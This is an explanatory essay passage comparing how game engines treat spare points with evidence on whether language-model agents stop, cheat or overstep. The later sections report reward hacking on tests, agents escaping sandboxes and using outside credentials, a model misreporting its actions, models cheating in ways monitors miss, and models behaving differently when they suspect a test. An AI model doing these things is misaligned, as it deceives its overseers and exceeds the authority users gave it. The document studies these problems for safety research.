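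Morandin and colleagues also had two strong amateurs judge forty won games without knowing which program had played them. Twenty were played by SAI on the milder setting and twenty by Leela Zero, a Go program that plays only to win. Against the same weak opponent, Leela Zero had won all 200 of its games and SAI had won 194. In the sample, Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The judges found no inferior moves in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 games and in 18 of SAI's 20. Because these were two different programs, the comparison between SAI's own settings is better evidence that the objective made the difference.

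KataGo takes a more direct approach. In the version that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the program adds a smaller reward for the score:

0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here x is the final lead, x₀ is the lead the program expects when it starts its search, and b is the width of the board. On a full-sized board, where b is 19, finishing one point better than expected adds about 0.013 to the reward, and finishing 100 points better adds 0.35. The reward levels off so that the program won't pursue huge but unlikely gains. If KataGo were certain to win by ten points, it would accept about a 0.6% risk of losing by half a point in exchange for one more point.

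Wu added this reward to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps, but did not test how much it changed the margins. Wu did test a related feature, which trains the network to predict the score and who will own each part of the board. Without that feature, the program's rating after about two days of training was 1139 instead of 1329. This difference shows the benefit of predicting the score, not of trying to raise it.

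KataGo also has a tiny bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score. The bias is enough to make the program pass in such cases, and together with another minor change it slightly shortens the end of the game.

### Adding a reason to finish

Leela Chess Zero's developers dealt with the shuffling in a similar way. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a new neural network output that predicts how many moves are left in the game. The developers hoped the search would use it to take "the shorter route towards winning". At first the feature did nothing unless users changed the settings, because the default threshold for using it was 1.0, which the program's evaluation could not exceed, according to the notes for a later version, *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.0-rc1*.

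Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* gives a lower default. The program's evaluation runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and the preference for shorter wins applies only above 0.80. This preference can add at most 0.03 to a move's score, equivalent to 1.5 percentage points in the chance of winning if a draw is impossible. Leela therefore ignores the length of the game while the result is in doubt, and when it is winning easily, it uses length to choose between moves that are about equally good. When it is losing badly, it prefers the longer game. Leela's settings for the final of a major computer championship used the same 0.80 threshold.

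Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much this shortened Leela's games. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson wrote that the new output did not appear to make Leela stronger but tended to reduce its "trolling" in endgames. We would expect this if the slow wins had been ties, but it is one user's impression and much weaker evidence than SAI's 400-game tests.

To finish games, the chess program Scorpio switches to a more conventional search when only nine pieces are left. Stockfish scores a forced mate by the number of moves it takes, so it always ranks a shorter mate above a longer one.

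### Does a strong program fight for every pawn?

In the essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from chess. He wrote that Stockfish defends its pawns tenaciously, without anything like human passion, simply because it is so good at steering games towards a win. He argued that it would be no simpler to build an equally strong version that let you take a pawn or two once it was sure of winning, because a general search for good outcomes already implies defending every pawn. He expects the same of AI that companies train on harder and harder problems.

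The reader who cited Redmond offered AlphaGo as a counterexample, and seems to be right about simplicity. AlphaGo's objective was about as simple as possible, and it led the program to play without trying to widen its winning margin. SAI's and KataGo's designers had to add something to make their programs play for more points.

Stockfish keeps playing for pawns in won games because its working objective counts them, not just because it is skilled at winning. Its search usually can't reach the end of the game, so it maximises an evaluation of the positions it does reach. That evaluation generally keeps rising as Stockfish wins more material, even when the game is no longer in doubt.

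But AlphaGo conceded points late in the game only when they made no difference to the result. If those points had mattered, it would have contested them. Other readers argued about whether a chess program could concede more than this. One noted that anyone can take three pawns from Stockfish by going after pawns and accepting defeat. Another replied that the pawns are worthless once the game is over, which is Yudkowsky's point about sunlight. A third suggested making Stockfish give up a pawn for nothing whenever it is more than 20 pawns ahead and would still be more than 15 ahead afterwards. The program would remain unbeatable, but the same reader conceded that it would be more complicated than ordinary Stockfish, and stable only because Stockfish has no effective way to improve itself.

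AlphaGo might keep or give away spare points, but it would not give up the win. It matters a great deal to people who share a world with a superintelligent system whether the system treats them more like the spare points or more like the win.

Goals are also unusually easy to satisfy in games, because once a game of Go ends, no further effort can make the win more certain. A system that has painted a car can always check the paint again, because some doubt remains about whether it has met even a capped goal. The rules of Go also exclude most of what worries people about superintelligence, since a program can't use its turn to acquire more processors or stop its opponent from playing.

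The program also doesn't usually control how much it searches. In Wu's rating matches, the programs searched a fixed 1,600 positions per move, however far ahead they were, so giving away points didn't reduce their work. These games therefore don't show whether such a program would stop working, or collect more resources, if either were a legal move. Leela came closest to such a choice when it gave up material for what looked like a slightly surer win.

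## What language-model agents do when they could stop

Unlike the Go and chess programs, a language-model agent can choose to stop working and can affect things outside a game. It is a language model that can take actions such as running code or opening files. It sees the result of each action and chooses the next, until it declares the job finished or runs out of time. But we can't read its objective in its source code, the way we can with a Go program. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour what goals, if any, it has learned.

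### Is cheating the shortest route?

The best-known version of the claim that AI systems take the shortest route began as a joke. In a tweet, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed the "Lebowski theorem", which holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than "hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* applies it to a machine built to make paperclips. The machine would see how hard it is to turn the universe into paperclips and would alter itself until it no longer cared, like the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Similarly, the clever machines in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress* either do a task or get out of it, whichever is easier. Some play stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

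The theorem is unproven, and it assumes that the system values reward itself and dislikes effort. Suppose a camera gives our painting system a reward of 1 when it detects a pink car. Putting a sheet of pink plastic over the lens is as good as painting the car if the system values the camera's reading, but worthless if it values the car being pink. A maximiser that values the reading would still have work to do after cheating, because someone might remove the plastic or switch the system off. It therefore has as much reason to guard the camera as a maximiser that values the car being pink has to guard the garage.

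It is hard to tell whether current models value reward, because a model that does what its developer wants usually gets a high score too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test this by changing what a model believes its developer wants and what it believes its grader (whatever scores its work) rewards. When the model believes these differ, its behaviour shows which it follows. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, reports that in this test OpenAI's o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. This supports Bach's first assumption for one model, though a model can also follow its grader as a means to something else.

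Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, on AI research, and occurred in every run of one task there. This was perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring program in the second set, or because the tasks were harder.

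Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. After one such run, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and got "no" every time. Instructions against cheating hardly helped. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original wording, 16 when asked not to cheat, 14 when asked not to reward hack, and 19 when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per wording, these differences could easily be due to chance. METR also paid people for high scores on its tasks, and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

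In 2026, how often models took unintended shortcuts varied widely between models and tests. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, such as skipping a verification step. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one, while a DeepSeek model took them 13.9% of the time. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring in at least one of eight settings, Grok 4 most often.

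The AI security company Gray Swan published one of the newest comparisons of how often models cheat, covering 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest cheating rate as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Gray Swan recommends aiming for nearly 0% because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. With an independent 0.8% risk at each of a hundred chances, an agent would have about a 55% probability of cheating at least once. With a 4.1% risk, the probability would be over 98%.

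Some apparent cheating has more innocent causes. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three leading models repeatedly rewrite code for graphics chips, keeping whichever version scored best. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. When Gallego tested the 53 winning programs on cases that hadn't been used for scoring, 16 lost their advantage. Gallego attributes these failures to a mixture of gaming, overfitting (fitting the measured cases too closely) and harmless causes.

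These rates don't show that models cheat to save effort, which is Bach's second assumption. An agent that cares only about its score will cheat whenever cheating is more likely to succeed. If cheating succeeds 50% of the time, the agent will work honestly on a task where honest work succeeds 90% of the time, but cheat on a harder one where honest work succeeds 10% of the time, even if cheating takes longer. This fits Thaman's finding that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

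It also fits how much trouble some agents have taken. Rogero describes agents that looked for another way to get the answers after developers blocked the first. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. An agent that disliked work would have given up much sooner. The evidence for laziness is weaker. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up a known answer. Looking up an answer is probably less work than finding one, but it is also more likely to be right, so we can't tell from these runs which reason mattered.

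More capable models don't consistently cheat more. In two of the comparisons Rogero collects, they generally did, though each had one developer's models as an exception. In a third, more capable models generally cheated less.

### Going beyond the task to finish it

An agent can also do the intended task but exceed its authority to finish it. Anthropic tests for this in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. In most of the roughly 1,800 scenarios, an agent could finish the task only by escaping, so the right response was usually to stop and say so. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

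| Model | Share of scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 overstepped less often than Mythos 5.1 even though it was more capable, but it still did so in 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios, or about 56. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 found security flaws at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. So a model can become more able to get out of a sandbox and do it less often, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train agents to stop.

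OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

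OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* that the model had also improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Jain doesn't say that the extra persistence caused the overstepping, but it would be a natural side effect, since an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to exceed its permissions.

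OpenAI's models have not become steadily better or worse in this respect. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was shelved, fell short of the company's standard. GPT-6.2 Astra then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

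Most overstepping is more mundane than an escape. *Reward Hacking*, a page of online notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists sweeping changes where a user needed a small fix, assumptions the model made without telling anyone, and failed actions that it retried hundreds of times. Anthropic found no sign of unexpected coherent goals behind this behavior. It can still annoy users, though, and an agent with wider permissions could do much more damage in the same way.

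### Knowing when the job is done

Some tasks, like heating a room to 20°C, have a right amount, and going past it makes things worse. In *BioBlue*, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested language models on simple simulations of such tasks. At each step, the model reads the current state and chooses an action. In some simulations it has to keep one or more quantities close to a target, and in another it has to harvest a resource without exhausting it.

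The models often did well at first. Some runs stayed on target to the end, but in others the models began increasing a quantity as if more were always better, or managed one quantity and neglected the rest. Once this started, they seldom recovered. The losses from such drift soon grow large. If the score falls with the square of the distance from the target, an agent that drifts one unit further at each step loses 1 point on the first step, 100 on the tenth and 10,000 on the hundredth.

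This is a bad sign for anyone who expects a stated target to restrain an agent, because the models understood the target well enough to meet it for a while. But these models are now old, and the cause may be less dramatic than a hidden preference for more. A language model tends to continue patterns in its input, which late in a long run consists largely of its own earlier moves, so two or three increases in a row might be enough to start a trend.

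Newer models sometimes carry on too long, like the agent that keeps inspecting the paint. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic judged the model weaker at biology than its larger models, partly because it checked its own work unproductively and built more than the job needed. He also passes on suggestions that users set the model to a lower effort level than they might expect to need, which can improve the results. Inspecting the paint at least made the agent more certain that the car was pink. An extra check that makes the work worse is a mistake, and we expect a more capable model to make fewer of them.

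Impossible tasks test more directly whether a model will stop. *Section 4a*, from the same notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on impossible coding problems, where the only honest course is to admit failure. The model cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The instruction cut cheating by nearly half in the newer model but by only a sixth in the older one, and it had made almost no difference to o3 in 2025. Models seem able to learn to follow an instruction to stop.

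Developers also train models to stop thinking sooner. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and can write far too much. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows the model QwQ giving 13 solutions in a row to that sum. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, changed the reward so that wrong answers get nothing and correct answers get less the longer they are relative to the model's other correct answers to the same question. The trained models wrote much less and lost little accuracy.

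The search-cost rule from earlier also applies to a model's thinking. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and every further 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) deducts 0.01. The model should keep thinking only while each 1,000 tokens raises its chance of being right by more than one percentage point. Under this rule, QwQ would stop after its first solution.

The rule also leads the model to skip some checks. Under the same penalty, a 2,000-token check that raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point isn't worthwhile, since it deducts 0.02 and adds 0.01. Skipping the check is sensible if it concerns the shade of pink, but not if it concerns whether the car belongs to the customer, because the token penalty leaves out the harm to the real owner. Skipping a verification step is one of the shortcuts that Thaman's benchmark counts as cheating, so training a model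 to think less could make it cheat more in this way. A model that thinks briefly may also take large actions, because ordering a thousand cars requires little reasoning.

### Does training select for persistence?

In its discussion of robust laziness, If Anyone Builds It argues that AI companies won't train agents to hold back, because doing so would interfere with the profits from "hard-going tenacious agents such as OpenAI's o1". The description is based on an incident in 2024, when OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills before release. A fault had kept the target of one puzzle from starting, so the puzzle couldn't be solved as intended, but o1 found another way to the answer. In its report on the model, OpenAI described this as an example of instrumental convergence, because o1 gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible. This was a single puzzle in a test where the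 model was supposed to break into things, so the rates measured since then are much better evidence.

Reinforcement learning on hard problems strengthens a model's tendency to keep trying, because giving up usually scores nothing while continuing sometimes succeeds. Developers could correct for this by including impossible tasks and rewarding the model for reporting that it can't do them.

Suppose a fraction p of the training tasks are impossible, and the model can't tell which. Reporting failure earns 1 on an impossible task and 0 on any other. Carrying on solves a fraction s of the possible tasks, and fools the grader on a fraction h of the impossible ones. Reporting failure then earns more on average only if

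p > (1 − p)s + ph.

| Possible tasks solved (s) | Impossible tasks where cheating works (h) | Share of impossible tasks needed (p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0 | more than 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | more than 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 0 | more than 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | more than 64% |

An abler model loses more by giving up, so developers need to include a larger share of impossible tasks to make giving up worthwhile. That makes it harder to train capable systems that stop, but an abler model would probably also be better at recognising impossible tasks. If it could always recognise them, it would get the most reward by reporting failure on only those tasks and carrying on with the rest, however rare the impossible ones were, as long as h was below 1. Selection for persisting no matter what comes from tasks where the model can't tell that it should stop, and from graders that it can fool.

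Companies have reasons to make agents persistent and to stop them from overstepping. OpenAI wanted a less lazy model, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but it also gave up a planned release because the model exceeded its permissions. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, but warns that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. Customers want agents that finish the job without deleting their files, so commercial pressure favours persistence and discourages overstepping that customers notice. It does much less to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, or harm that nobody traces back to the agent.

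### Do abler models act more like maximisers?

An agent can be persistent without being consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested the consistency of language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looking for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Larger models made choices that fitted a single set of utilities better and contained fewer circular preferences. They also valued gambles closer to their expected utility.

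This is some evidence that models become more like the maximiser in the theorems as they become more capable. But it concerns the choices models make when asked a question, which is very different from carrying out a plan. A perfectly consistent agent can also have a capped goal, so we can't tell from this finding whether more capable models would be harder to satisfy.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do over repeated attempts at the same task. They wanted to know whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting nonsensically. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far off it is on average, and variance, which is how much it differs from one attempt to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance is its "error-incoherence". In the simplest version, the average squared error is the square of the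 bias plus the variance. Here are three agents that should each paint one car:

| What the agent does | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always paints three cars | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Paints one car or five, equally often | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Paints no cars or two, equally often | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The first agent behaves as though it had the wrong goal, while the third behaves incoherently. Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments. The increase in incoherence is evidence against the view that present-day agents relentlessly pursue a mistaken goal, especially on long tasks, where the worry about takeover would apply.

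Error-incoherence is a share of a model's error, not an amount, so this finding is less comforting than it sounds. A model can make a hundredth as many mistakes as its predecessor and have the same score. Both studies can also be right, just as a chess player may want to win every game and still blunder at random in long ones. If more capable models have more settled preferences, and their long plans fail mostly by accident, then models that executed plans better would get what they prefer. It would then matter a great deal whether those preferences have a cap.

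### What a test can miss

Counting escapes doesn't distinguish an agent that accepted the limits of its sandbox from one that failed to find a way past them. The more capable version of Mythos escaped less, which is some evidence that it accepted the limits, but the comparison covers only the kinds of escape that present models can find and that Anthropic thought to include. A superintelligent system would presumably have many more ways to finish any task, so each limit would have to hold despite many more tempting ways around it.

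Models also increasingly produce text saying that they may be in a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI lists the same problem as a limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model oversteps in 0.5% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of the test cases, the measured rate will be about 1.5%. In real use, where it might suspect a test much less often, the rate could be more than ten times as high. A real model might behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test, but the test results alone can't rule out the worse case.

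How far we can trust a lower cheating rate depends on how developers achieved it. METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating in ways the monitor misses. If a monitor catches 80% of obvious cheats and 10% of subtle ones, training that only turned a hundred obvious cheats into subtle ones would cut the number caught from 80 to 10 without making the model cheat less. METR thinks it safer to repair the scoring program each time a model finds a flaw in it, because the cheat then stops working whether or not a monitor would catch it.

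A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. The cheating made it nearly impossible to measure the model's ability. METR estimates how long a software task, timed by how long it takes a person, can be before a model completes it only half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

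METR nevertheless found the openness of this misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It added that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Measured rates of this misbehaviour in the best models have since fallen sharply. METR says outside testers would need deep access to the developers' internal systems to find out whether the models now cheat less or hide it better, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.
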